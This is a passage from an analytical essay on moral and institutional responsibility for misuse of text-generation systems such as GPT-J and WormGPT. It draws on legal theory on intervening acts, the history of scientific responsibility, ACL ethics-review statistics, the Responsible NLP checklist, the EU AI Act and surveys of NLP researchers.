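The demand not to build is the hardest to justify. Douglas accepts that some research could be too dangerous to pursue, but thinks only extreme cases would justify a ban, such as knowledge useful only for causing egregious harm. Researchers can't be sure what they will discover, and there are usually other ways to limit the damage. She expects the vast majority of research to continue, with some changes in how scientists do it. DeepNude may meet her standard for a ban, but a program that also helps to detect forgeries does not.

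Open release is a closer decision, and it depends on how much the program adds to what chatbots can already do. The case for a cheap safeguard is stronger. If the group can answer its research question using nineteenth-century letters, training the program to imitate only those writers might cost €1,000 and prevent nearly all the harm, which is €5,000 even on the lower estimate. Some criminals could still use the program, but an employee is unlikely to transfer money in response to a message that reads like a nineteenth-century letter.

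## The view that responsibility lies with those who misuse or deploy a system

Suppose the university group publishes its style-imitating program without restrictions, and a fraudster uses it to steal from a company. Someone who blames only the fraudster can accept that the group foresaw the danger, and even that the theft would have failed without the program. They blame the fraudster because only the fraudster decided to commit the crime. On this view, builders are responsible for their own conduct, including deploying their own systems, but not for what others do with a system after its release.

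### The intervening act

Lawyers call such a decision a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between one person's conduct and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of it in a 1959 book. Their central principle is that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law article that criticises their account, quotes this principle.

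The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had supplied heroin to a drug user, who injected himself and died. The judges decided that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an informed adult who had chosen to inject. EleutherAI seems to have a stronger case than the supplier, because it had no dealings with WormGPT's customers and a fraudster has no addiction to make his choice less free.

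One can accept this argument and still hold that the builder contributed to the harm. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry by the legal philosopher John Gardner, describes two stages in a court's reasoning. The court first asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the contribution was of the right kind to make the defendant responsible. A court could therefore find that the harm would not have happened without the builder's work and still not hold the builder responsible.

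In one of Gardner's examples, a police officer called to a burgled house steals the owner's wallet. The burglar's crime brought the officer there, but a court is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the missing wallet. Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. GPT-J gave fraudsters an opportunity, but they already had a financial reason to commit fraud. Non-lawyers seem to think similarly. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds good evidence for the importance Hart and Honoré attach to human choice.

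However, people sometimes remain responsible for what others freely do. In the *Dorset Yacht* case of 1970, a government department had sent young offenders on a trip to the seaside, where they vandalised yachts. Their behaviour was too predictable to count as an intervening act, so the department was responsible in civil law, though Gardner thinks a criminal court would normally have treated the department as an accomplice at most. Feinberg, whose definitions of recklessness and negligence Douglas borrowed, made predictability the general test. The more predictable someone's behaviour is, even when it is voluntary, the less it reduces the responsibility of the person who acted earlier.

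Feinberg also considered how much pressure the first person had put on the second. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his approach to a woman who poured acid over her former lover. After months of constant pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, and doctors gave him a lethal injection. The article argues that she caused his death, since he chose to die only because her attack had ruined his life. The jury did not find that she caused his death, and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm instead of murder.

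These two considerations conflict when applied to a builder such as EleutherAI. Criminals were always likely to take an interest in GPT-J, which counts against EleutherAI, but it did nothing to push them into crime. It also had no authority over the people who downloaded the model, whereas the department in *Dorset Yacht* was in charge of the offenders. WormGPT's seller has a much weaker defence because he advertised to criminals. If he meant them to commit fraud, the legal adage that "intended consequences are never too remote" would apply to him.

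### Tools with countless uses

In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They point out that a phishing email is usually just an ordinary email, and that the damage comes from the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

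If only the user knows what an email is for, it seems natural to hold the user responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, near the point of attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise favours spreading defences across society, on the grounds that a single chokepoint is brittle.

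Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they consider wrong whatever anyone does with them. They say builders should train models to refuse requests for these images. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction. It agrees that some safeguards belong in the model and argues that others belong in the surrounding system.

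Builders also cannot list everything people might do with a general tool, especially once others combine it with something else. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, combining a hacking tool with a language model can produce something that can perform tasks outside the original scope. The paper says the user ordinarily has primary responsibility, but it leaves open how much of that responsibility developers share.

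Some tools' designs favour a particular use, though. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) examines the claim that technology is neutral. To refute it, a critic has to show that a technology's design gives good reason to expect effects that serve a particular value, and the paper argues that some AI meets this standard. DeepNude's design gave good reason to expect that it would be used to humiliate women, but it is much harder to find anything in GPT-J's design that favours fraud over poetry or customer service.

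Restricting a general tool also takes it away from honest users, who are no more responsible for fraud than the tool's builder is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of the objections to controls on models compelling, including that these controls hold back science and useful applications while doing little to prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that computer security specialists have generally concluded that we are better off when everyone has attack tools than when only attackers do. Whether this is also true for language models depends on evidence about particular kinds of misuse.

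### Bridgman's defence of scientific freedom

Bridgman, who won the 1946 Nobel Prize in Physics, argued in his 1947 essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility" that society must not hold scientists specially responsible for how people use their discoveries. Anyone who takes up the challenge of understanding nature, he wrote, "can dare to accept no handicaps". Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, also quotes his remark to *Time* about the atomic bomb: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God."

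Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The first, which she rejects, is that knowledge outweighs everything. The second, a weaker one, is that making scientists responsible for the results of their research would burden science so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. Jalloh proposes a third reading, in which only the values of science should guide people in their work as scientists, but they may take on other responsibilities voluntarily or as citizens.

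This reading fits Bridgman's life better. During the Second World War he studied uranium under enormous pressure for the American bomb project, and his work contributed to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, he wrote to Bethe that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He worried even more that the public would turn against science if it later learned that scientists had taken such a chance carelessly. In 1955 he signed a manifesto urging peace in the face of the hydrogen bomb. Bridgman did think about consequences, but he did not want society to require him to.

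In the lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Robert Oppenheimer (1948), who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, expected little to come of scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work. He is usually contrasted with Bridgman because he said in the same lecture that "the physicists have known sin". Oppenheimer did not argue against scientists taking this responsibility, but he thought it had been ineffective and would be again, since no scientist can predict what research will produce except knowledge. He believed a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigour of science.

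Both men were thinking mainly of discoveries, and their arguments apply less well to finished products. Nobody in the early days of atomic physics could have listed its uses, but a team about to release a text generator can at least test whether it writes fraudulent invoices. The team can also often publish its findings without releasing the model. NLP researchers might answer that their colleagues cannot properly check those findings without the model, and that discoveries are therefore harder to separate from products in their field than they were in physics.

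### The 2024 survey of text-generation researchers

The comparison with tools also came up in van Miltenburg's survey of SIGGEN, ACL's special interest group on text generation. Vera Demberg, a member of ACL's executive board, had asked all the society's special interest groups about the possible harms of their technology, ways to raise awareness of those harms, research topics that were out of bounds, and relevant regulations. Van Miltenburg, who chaired SIGGEN at the time, put the questions to its members in October 2024 and published the results in January 2025.

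Only 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list responded. Van Miltenburg presumes that they do not represent the membership, and he did not ask whether they worked in universities or companies because he wanted to keep the survey short. The answers are useful mainly for their reasoning. Respondents mentioned disinformation, impersonation and the undermining of academic integrity, and three mentioned scams or phishing.

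Two respondents seemed to see no point in the question. One accepted that people could use natural language generation (NLG) maliciously, like any other technology, but wrote, "I don't see the specificity to NLG technology". The other called it "a ridiculous question" and asked about the negative effects of "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink". Van Miltenburg agrees that people can use anything for bad purposes, but replies that academics have a privileged position because society pays them to acquire and share knowledge, so they should ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it.

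His reply does not show that a text generator differs from a hammer. It bases the duty on the researcher's position, so it applies better to a professor than to EleutherAI's volunteers. His answer to a third respondent, who had pointed out that nobody forces people to use AI, is stronger. People who don't use AI can still suffer when others use it, for example to commit fraud.

Seven of the 23 thought that some topics which might otherwise belong to text-generation research were ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples were:

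- imitating the style of authors whose work is under copyright;
- encouraging one-sided emotional relationships with AI companions;
- other forms of impersonation;
- writing persuasive text to manipulate people;
- generating malicious content;
- military applications.

Some of the other 16 may have been unsure rather than convinced that everything was permissible, because respondents could also answer "maybe/unsure" and van Miltenburg does not report how many did. He thinks researchers can have good reasons to study each topic on the list but should handle it with care. For example, the university group's program would fall under impersonation but could help detect forgeries.

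Two sceptics among 23 volunteers are too few to show how common their attitude is. DataKind UK surveyed 99 data scientists and others in its network, and only 7% held data scientists and developers ultimately responsible for ensuring that AI did not harm society. The most popular answer, at 26%, was that several parties such as governments and corporations shared the responsibility, followed by government alone at 20%, so the respondents were not simply passing it to misusers. When asked whether they would write code they believed could be harmful, 56% said they might, depending on the product and the circumstances, 42% said they would refuse if they had misgivings, and 3% said they would go ahead anyway.

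### Duties that remain

Hovy and Spruit took a milder position than the respondent who mentioned matches and hammers. They wrote that researchers "may not directly be held responsible," which leaves room for indirect responsibility, and they asked researchers to raise awareness of possible harm. They considered dual-use problems "hardly addressable on the level of the individual researcher" and called for the whole field to work on them together. Some scholars refuse military funding, and Hovy and Spruit left that decision to the individual.

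In this view, someone who publishes a method for detecting fake reviews should also explain that similar methods can write them. The explanation warns review sites what to expect, although it will not stop a dishonest hotel owner and might give him the idea. Hovy and Spruit thought researchers should lead such discussions because the public debate tended either to dismiss AI or to exaggerate its dangers.

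Even if users are mainly responsible for misuse, developers can still have duties. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), which is mostly about users' duties, says developers should build systems that resist manipulation and that sharing responsibility does not lessen it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones. That would not make developers guilty of their customers' crimes, just as an employer is not guilty of an employee's negligence when the law makes the employer pay for it. The argument from profit applies more easily to OpenAI than to EleutherAI, which released GPT-J for free.

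The intervening-act argument does not remove these duties either, because it concerns only responsibility for a harmful outcome. The law also forbids some conduct whether or not it causes harm, such as the unlawful possession of firearms. Releasing a system carelessly could be wrong in the same way, even if the fraudster alone is responsible for the fraud.

Researchers who disagreed with the Metasurvey's misuse statement may still believe that builders have duties. They might think it acceptable to release an easily misused system if its builders warn users and add safeguards, just as a shop may sell kitchen knives but should refuse one to a customer who has just threatened his wife. Anyone who believes that builders have no duties ought to have disagreed with the statement, so at most 41% of those who took a side could hold that belief, and the real share is probably much smaller.

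### Where the comparison with tools weakens

A language model is most like a hammer when it has many legitimate uses, its developer cannot see what people do with it, and criminals could get similar help elsewhere. GPT-J met the first two conditions when EleutherAI released it, but whether it met the third would have to be established with evidence.

The comparison is less convincing when one person can do harm on a large scale. A fraudster with a text generator can send thousands of different messages, each written for its recipient, while a burglar with a hammer breaks one window at a time. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails from public information about a particular person. Defenders of the comparison can answer that the printing press and email also let one swindler defraud more people, and that few people blame their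 inventors for fraud. This is a good answer about blame for a particular crime but a weaker argument against precautions, such as the spam filters that email providers use, because larger possible losses justify more of them.

Language models also reduce the skill a criminal needs. Someone with poor English can now produce a convincing business letter in seconds. Defenders reply that helping people write is the purpose of the product, and that writing is often not the hard part of a serious crime. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a bioterrorist, who would still have to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them and spread the disease.

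Invoice fraud fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well, because the email may not need a malicious link or attachment. In SlashNext's test of WormGPT, the persuasive text was most of the attack. However, an honest supplier might send the same words, and only the sender knows that the invoice is false. The argument also becomes weaker as AI systems carry out more of the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted early warning of AI that could automate a whole cyberattack, from studying the victim's social media to hiding the traces.

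The comparison between a language model and a hammer is weakest when the developer keeps control of the model. A toolmaker loses control of a hammer once it is sold, as EleutherAI lost control of GPT-J once it released the model, but a company that hosts its own model can still monitor how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a notable advantage of closed models, because hundreds of requests from one account can reveal a purpose that a single email does not. A company that recognises scammers among its users and continues to serve them can hardly argue that its involvement ended before their crimes.

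People who hold deployers responsible can also hold a company responsible when it hosts its own model, because it is then a deployer as well as a builder. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. OpenAI would then have to watch for scammers on ChatGPT, and anyone who offered GPT-J on a website would have to watch for them there, but EleutherAI, which built GPT-J, would not. This arrangement works only if the deployer wants to prevent misuse. When the deployer sells to criminals, as WormGPT's creator did, the builder may be the last party before the crime who wanted to take precautions.

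## The view that responsibility belongs to institutions

Even builders who want to take precautions may struggle to do so alone. A doctoral student in the university group might have doubts about releasing its style-imitating program, but if she objects, another group could publish a similar one a month later. She also knows little about how fraudsters work and has a thesis to finish. The fraudster is still to blame for the fraud, but some researchers conclude that the duty to prevent misuse belongs mainly to conferences, employers and governments, which have more power, time and information than any one person.

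Institutions' advantage is clearest when builders compete. A conference or a government can make one rule for every group that might write such a program, so none can use the others as an excuse.

Time and expertise are also unevenly spread. Van Miltenburg calls his position privileged because a full-time academic can spend time on dual use. One problem raised in his survey is that researchers in industry may have no ethics board to consult. His respondents suggested rules at five levels: universities, governments, the research community, the profession and the registries that control website names. A registry, for example, could act against content farms, which fill websites with generated text, while an individual researcher could not.

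Universities already review some research, but their ethics boards mainly protect participants. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for ACL's conferences, warns authors that a board's approval does not excuse them from discussing their work's effects on society. If a study had volunteers read emails imitated by a program, a board could approve it without asking what a fraudster would do with the program.

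Supporters of this view don't necessarily excuse researchers. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of machine translation in emergencies, calls for clear ways to hold the developers, sellers and providers of such systems accountable. It also argues that laws and public education are unlikely to be enough unless researchers take an active part. The paper is about mistranslation rather than misuse, but its reasoning could also apply to a chatbot that criminals exploit.

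### A program that predicts prison terms

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked who should decide whether NLP research is acceptable, and on what basis. Their example was a 2019 paper from EMNLP, one of ACL's main conferences, in which Chen and colleagues trained a program on real Chinese court cases. The program predicted a prison term for each charge from the description of a case, then an overall sentence from those terms.

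Leins and colleagues first noted that Chen and colleagues had removed the defendants' first names from the data but left their surnames and other names, so readers might still recognise some of them, especially members of ethnic minorities or people from thinly populated areas. Chen and colleagues mentioned no ethics review and no contact with defendants or court officials. If a court later cleared a defendant, the dataset would still record him as guilty. The court records were public, and other groups had already presented work on similar data at major conferences, but Leins and colleagues did not accept precedent as an excuse.

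Chen and colleagues had suggested that judges could use the program to check other judges' decisions. Leins and colleagues thought the main problem was this primary use, rather than misuse or dual use, by which they mean using a system for a purpose other than the one it was built for. They asked how much weight a judge should give to the prediction and what biases the program had learned. They thought one could argue that algorithms should play no part in decisions about human freedom.

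If a court used the program as intended and passed an unfair sentence, nobody would have misused it. The court would be responsible as the deployer, but it is also part of the state. If such decisions were left to governments, the Chinese state would be judging a tool for its own courts, which is a good reason to want another institution involved as well.

In 2019 the conference's call for papers dealt with anonymity, duplicate submission, originality and the truth of the results, but reviewers had no rule or procedure for rejecting a paper because of its effects on society. Leins and colleagues compared this with the case of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. When he submitted his paper to an American journal, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence, which it later granted. In their account, language models are not subject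 to such export controls, and ACL has no comparable power over its authors.

Leins and colleagues welcomed ACL's decision to adopt the ACM code and EMNLP's 2020 rule allowing it to reject papers on ethical grounds. But they doubted that ACL should become an "ethical gatekeeper" or had the resources to be one. They saw a stronger case for documentation. Authors would describe the origin and contents of each new dataset, and might also have to supply a risk assessment with each program or model, including a plan for managing any risks.

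### How ethics review works

ACL's conferences now have the procedure that EMNLP lacked in 2019. Details vary, but a paper that raises concerns usually goes through these steps:

1. An ordinary reviewer, or the editor who oversees the reviews, flags the paper and should explain why.
2. The ethics chairs discard mistaken flags. For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of 48 hours for this.
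3. One or two ethics reviewers examine the paper's ethical problems, leave its technical quality to others, and suggest how the authors could address each problem.
4. The ethics committee recommends accepting the paper as it is, accepting it on conditions, or rejecting it on ethical grounds.
5. If the paper is accepted on conditions, the committee checks the final version, and the conference rejects the paper if the authors have not met them.

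The committee only advises. Under the rules ACL published in 2021, the program chairs, who run the overall selection of papers, make the final decision.

Reviewers mistakenly flag many papers for ethics review. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained that reviewers flagged a huge majority of papers without giving a reason, or wrote something like "No ethical concerns" in the space for one. Other reviewers assumed that any paper on a sensitive topic needed a full ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warned that needless flags add to the workload and might delay valuable research.

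ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tell reviewers to look for "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. Although the guidelines add that norms evolve, this test is weak when the norms are the problem. Other researchers had already published work on similar court data, so a reviewer who applied the test literally might have passed the prison-term paper.

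### What the committee's records show

The table gives the figures from the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. NAACL and EACL are the conferences of ACL's North American and European chapters, and ACL-IJCNLP was ACL's main conference in 2021.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
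| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits EMNLP 2021, for which the committee's records show 145 conditional acceptances among 76 reviewed papers, an obvious error. It also omits EMNLP 2024, which has no figure for rejections.

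The conferences did not all count the same things. The EMNLP 2023 records list two rejections but also include a note that no paper was ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. The 51 conditional acceptances at ACL 2024 include papers with only minor problems. The EACL 2026 ethics chair was unsure of the outcome and thought some editors might have used the ethics reviews in their own decisions.

The ethics committee for ACL-IJCNLP 2021 rejected no papers, but ethical objections kept at least one out of the conference. An editor rejected that paper for ethical reasons during ordinary reviewing, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand. The committee recommended rejecting two others, but the conference had rejected both on technical grounds before the ethics review finished.

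The NAACL 2021 ethics committee reviewed 113 papers, but its chairs report that they made recommendations on only 30, because the others already looked likely to be rejected. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. They therefore wanted changes or rejection for 19 of the 30 papers, or 63%. Dividing those 19 by all 113 papers gives 17%, which makes the committee look more lenient than it was.

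Ethics review seems to change papers far more often than it stops them, but the records don't show how many of the changes concerned misuse. Much of the reviewing has been about how researchers carry out their studies. The NAACL chairs' specific advice covered fair pay for people who label data, collecting data from websites, assumptions about people's identity, and energy use.

The official guidance is inconsistent about whether ethics review should cover misuse. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* states in one place that ethics chairs should deal only with how authors carried out the research, but elsewhere lists potential harmful applications among the problems ethics reviewers should look for.

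The ACL Ethics Committee's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026), still a work in progress in March, lists new members, updated teaching materials and a new page of conference records. The committee also helped choose the winner of a social impact award at EACL 2026, a role that lets it encourage good work as well as criticise bad work. The report contains no new figures on ethics review.

The main conference in July was much larger than those of 2021. It received 12,148 submissions and thanked 171 ethics reviewers (ACL, 2026). The ACL Ethics Committee's records have no entry yet for ACL 2026, but if about 4% of submissions had a full ethics review, as the committee reports for past years, that would be about 490 papers, or just under three per reviewer. Even so, the committee describes itself as "sorely lacking" people for all the reviewing it would like to do.

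ACL showed at that conference that it can be strict, rejecting more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited works that do not exist. It used software to find suspicious references, and then people confirmed that each one was false. These rejections concerned honesty in publishing, not social harm. Rejecting a paper because criminals might misuse it requires reviewers to rely on a prediction rather than a fact anyone can look up.

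### The Responsible NLP checklist

Most papers never reach the ethics committee, but every author who submits through ACL Rolling Review must complete the Responsible NLP checklist. One question, which applies to every paper, is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The instructions mention disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. They also ask authors to consider dual use, which they define broadly to include misuse, errors and the effects of a system that works as intended.

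An author who answers "yes" must say where the paper discusses the issue, and one who answers "no" must explain why. A "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review will reject a submission without full review if its authors systematically leave out these details. Misleading answers can have the same result, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included their completed checklists, partly in the hope that authors will think harder about answers their colleagues can read.

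Critics fear that such forms turn ethics into box-ticking. The Ethics Committee itself does not want to provide an ethics checklist, because people might think that ticking every box made their research ethical. The Aberdeen group's *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* supports some of this criticism. It found that 44.9% of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" in the main-conference checklists from EMNLP 2025 were blank or no more than ten words long. On the question about risks, authors left 17.1% of the explanations blank, the highest share for any question.

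The study also reports that 53% of authors dismissed the risks or social effects of their work, but that wording is too strong. The figure appears to include "not applicable" as well as "no", and ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be basic research with no particular application. An author who improves a method for finding verbs may reasonably have nothing to say about criminal uses. Counting words is also a crude way to judge an explanation, as the study acknowledges. The evidence of carelessness is stronger, because the study's detailed results show contradictory answers in 15.5% of the main-conference checklists, well above the 6% given in its summary.

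The study recommends that the form reject blank explanations and that reviewers look more closely at papers that do not discuss risks. Rejecting blank explanations would be easy, but closer review could backfire if authors came to expect trouble for an honest "no", because they could add an empty sentence about risks and answer "yes". Authors may already feel some pressure to do this. The study describes an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers have more to report, but authors could easily conclude that answering "yes" improves their chances.

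### Censorship and differences between cultures

Researchers may also worry that ethics review will discourage legitimate work. Students on the course described by Nissim and colleagues prepared to ask a member of ACL's ethics committee whether stricter guidelines would make people avoid controversial topics. The small number of rejections is some reassurance, but it does not show whether this happens, because the records do not include papers that people were afraid to write.

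The chairs of NAACL's 2021 ethics review responded to this kind of worry by using the review to teach. They thought a punitive process would be counterproductive and that papers could not sensibly be divided into wholly ethical and wholly unethical ones. They had even weak papers reviewed so that authors with no chance of acceptance could still learn something.

Authors can also publish a rejected paper elsewhere, so a conference's rejection is much less than a ban. This weakens both the objection about censorship and the case for relying on conferences to prevent misuse. EleutherAI, for example, did not need a conference's permission to put GPT-J online. Review also comes late, after researchers have built the system and perhaps released it. The NAACL chairs made a similar point about privacy, arguing that if authors collected their data improperly, nothing they write in the paper can undo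 the harm.

Differences in national law are a further difficulty, because researchers from many countries submit to the same conferences. Leins and colleagues point out that people in the United States and Australia have studied how a defendant's race or the time of day affects judges' decisions. France made it a crime in 2019 to analyse individual judges' decisions with algorithms, so a French researcher could face up to five years in prison for work that American researchers do openly.

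ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to apply ACL's code of ethics rather than national laws. It would be wrong, for example, to criticise authors abroad for paying less than the British minimum wage, though a reviewer could ask whether they paid a local living wage. But the guidelines are not neutral between cultures. In one of their examples, a system could reveal that people are gay or transgender, which the authors' society considers immoral or illegal. The guidelines suggest the reviewer might refer the authors to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This seems right, since the people at risk need protection most where the law is against them, but authors who reject the declaration will see it as imposed from outside.

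NAACL recruited an ethics committee of 40 people, including the two chairs, from 22 countries. Twenty-five worked in Europe, the United States or Canada, six in Asia, five in Latin America and four in Africa. No reviewer judged a paper from their own country. The ACL Ethics Committee recommends the same rule because reviewers may come under pressure from their employers or governments. But the rule may exclude the reviewer best able to explain how a local court or police force would use a system.

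### Government regulation since 2022

Governments can set rules for systems that are never submitted to a conference. In the Metasurvey, 41% of those who took a side wanted governments to regulate NLP systems. At the time, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which became law in 2024.

The EU AI Act applies to organisations that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under the timetable in the 2024 law, from August 2025 they had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

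These stricter duties are aimed at companies such as OpenAI. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each word or piece of a word in the training. For GPT-J, this gives:

6 × (6 × 10⁹ parameters) × (4 × 10¹¹ pieces of text) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

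That is about one seven-hundredth of the threshold. Free and open-source models below it are exempt from some documentation duties, and the Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research. A volunteer group that released something like GPT-J today would therefore face few of the duties that apply to OpenAI, although a small model can also be useful to criminals.

The United States has relied on promises from companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in December 2026. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set January dates for control standards and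 board reviews. But the accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Outside auditors could catch failures that a company's staff overlook or prefer not to mention. But auditors may hesitate to criticise the company that pays them, a familiar problem in financial auditing. They can examine how a company decides to release an open-weight model, but they cannot monitor what other people do with their copies.

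It is unclear whether NLP researchers now support regulation more than they did in 2022, because no later survey appears to have repeated the Metasurvey's question. Regulation has grown, but this is not evidence of greater support among researchers, since governments did not need their approval. Van Miltenburg's respondents knew of the AI Act and suggested that governments could regulate particular dual-use problems, but his report does not give the number who favoured this.

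The 41% might understate support in 2022 for a law like the European one, because the Metasurvey's statement did not separate development from deployment. Someone who opposed government control of university research could have rejected the statement but still accepted a law that exempts such research and regulates companies when they put a model on the market.

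## Whether researchers can foresee misuse, and what they do about it

A duty to prevent foreseeable misuse requires nothing of anyone if nobody can foresee misuse. Giving the duty to institutions doesn't remove the problem, because ethics reviewers and regulators also have to predict what people will do with a system. Even a builder who predicts that fraudsters will want a text generator can't judge whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks without at least a rough idea of how likely the misuse is and how much harm it would do.

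### Concern and action among 48 researchers

Kaffee and colleagues asked NLP researchers and practitioners what misuse they expected and what they did about it. Their online survey ran from April to the end of June 2022, overlapping with the Metasurvey, and they advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 finished. Most of the 48 worked in academia, and PhD students were the largest group. Nearly all were in Europe or North America, while three worked in Asia and one in Africa.

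| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Dual use is somewhat or very important to my research | 77% |
| I think about it often or always | 46% |
| I feel positive about my institution's support in preventing misuse | 37.5% |
| I take no steps to limit misuse | 31.8% |
| I choose tasks that I think are hard to misuse | 22.7% |

The last two percentages cannot be shares of 48 people, but they fit 14 and 10 out of 44, or 7 and 5 out of 22. Kaffee and colleagues sorted free-text answers to this question into categories, and they probably calculated the percentages from only the answers they could sort. The exact number of respondents who did nothing is therefore unclear.

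Respondents who did something about misuse mostly relied on their choice of topic. One favoured "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful", but respondents did not explain how they recognised such tasks. Others wrote ethics statements, documented the limits of their data or restricted access to what they had made.

Of the 48 people in the sample, 37 called dual use important and only 22 thought about it often or always, so at least 15 considered it important without often thinking about it. Applying this to the whole field is much riskier. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 46% who thought about it often or always would be about 14 points, and these people had chosen to complete a questionnaire about dual use. Although one respondent ended with the comment "Please don't ruin science," Kaffee and colleagues expect that interest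 in the subject made people more likely to finish.

If they are right, researchers in general probably think about misuse less than the respondents did. Their concern would be lower too, so the gap is not necessarily wider in the field. Most of those who dropped out answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves. Some may have been put off by the work, since the form asked people to describe harmful uses of every task they had listed.

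Taking no precautions is not always a failing. A researcher who studies how to split Chinese text into words could agree that dual use matters and still have no sensible precaution to take. The survey had no question about whether respondents had rejected precautions or never thought of any.

Respondents could also tick the stages of a project at which they considered misuse, and 58.3% ticked "At none of these stages". Kaffee and colleagues take this to mean that the listed stages did not fit, because respondents also picked other stages. They mostly picked developing ideas and writing papers. Fewer considered misuse after submitting or publishing, when outsiders can start to use the work.

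### The harms they named and the checklist

The respondents worked on 180 tasks. They often mentioned misuse for manipulation, such as spreading disinformation or polarising people, for oppressing marginalised groups, and for surveillance by governments or companies. They also named fraud and other crime, censorship, plagiarism, military uses and "ethics washing" (making questionable work look ethical). They then rated each task's vulnerability to misuse from 1 to 5, and the table shows some of the averages.

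| Area | Average vulnerability | Harms named |
|---|---|---|
| NLP applications | 4.3 | crime, oppression, manipulation |
| Text generation | 3.8 | crime, cyberbullying, manipulation, oppression, ethics washing |
| Machine translation | 3.3 | surveillance, crime |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 3.0 | ethics washing, manipulation |
| Information retrieval and text mining | 2.7 | surveillance |

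Some averages may be based on as few as three answers, so one person could change them by more than a point. It is still odd that information retrieval came last, since a government that wants to read everyone's messages needs good tools for searching text.

From these answers, Kaffee and colleagues drew up a checklist for authors. In plain terms, it asks:

1. Did you explain the intended use of what you made?
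2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could anyone use it for military purposes?
4. Could anyone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could anyone use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
6. Did you use your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
7. Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse?
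8. Did your institution's ethics board review your work for dual use and approve it?

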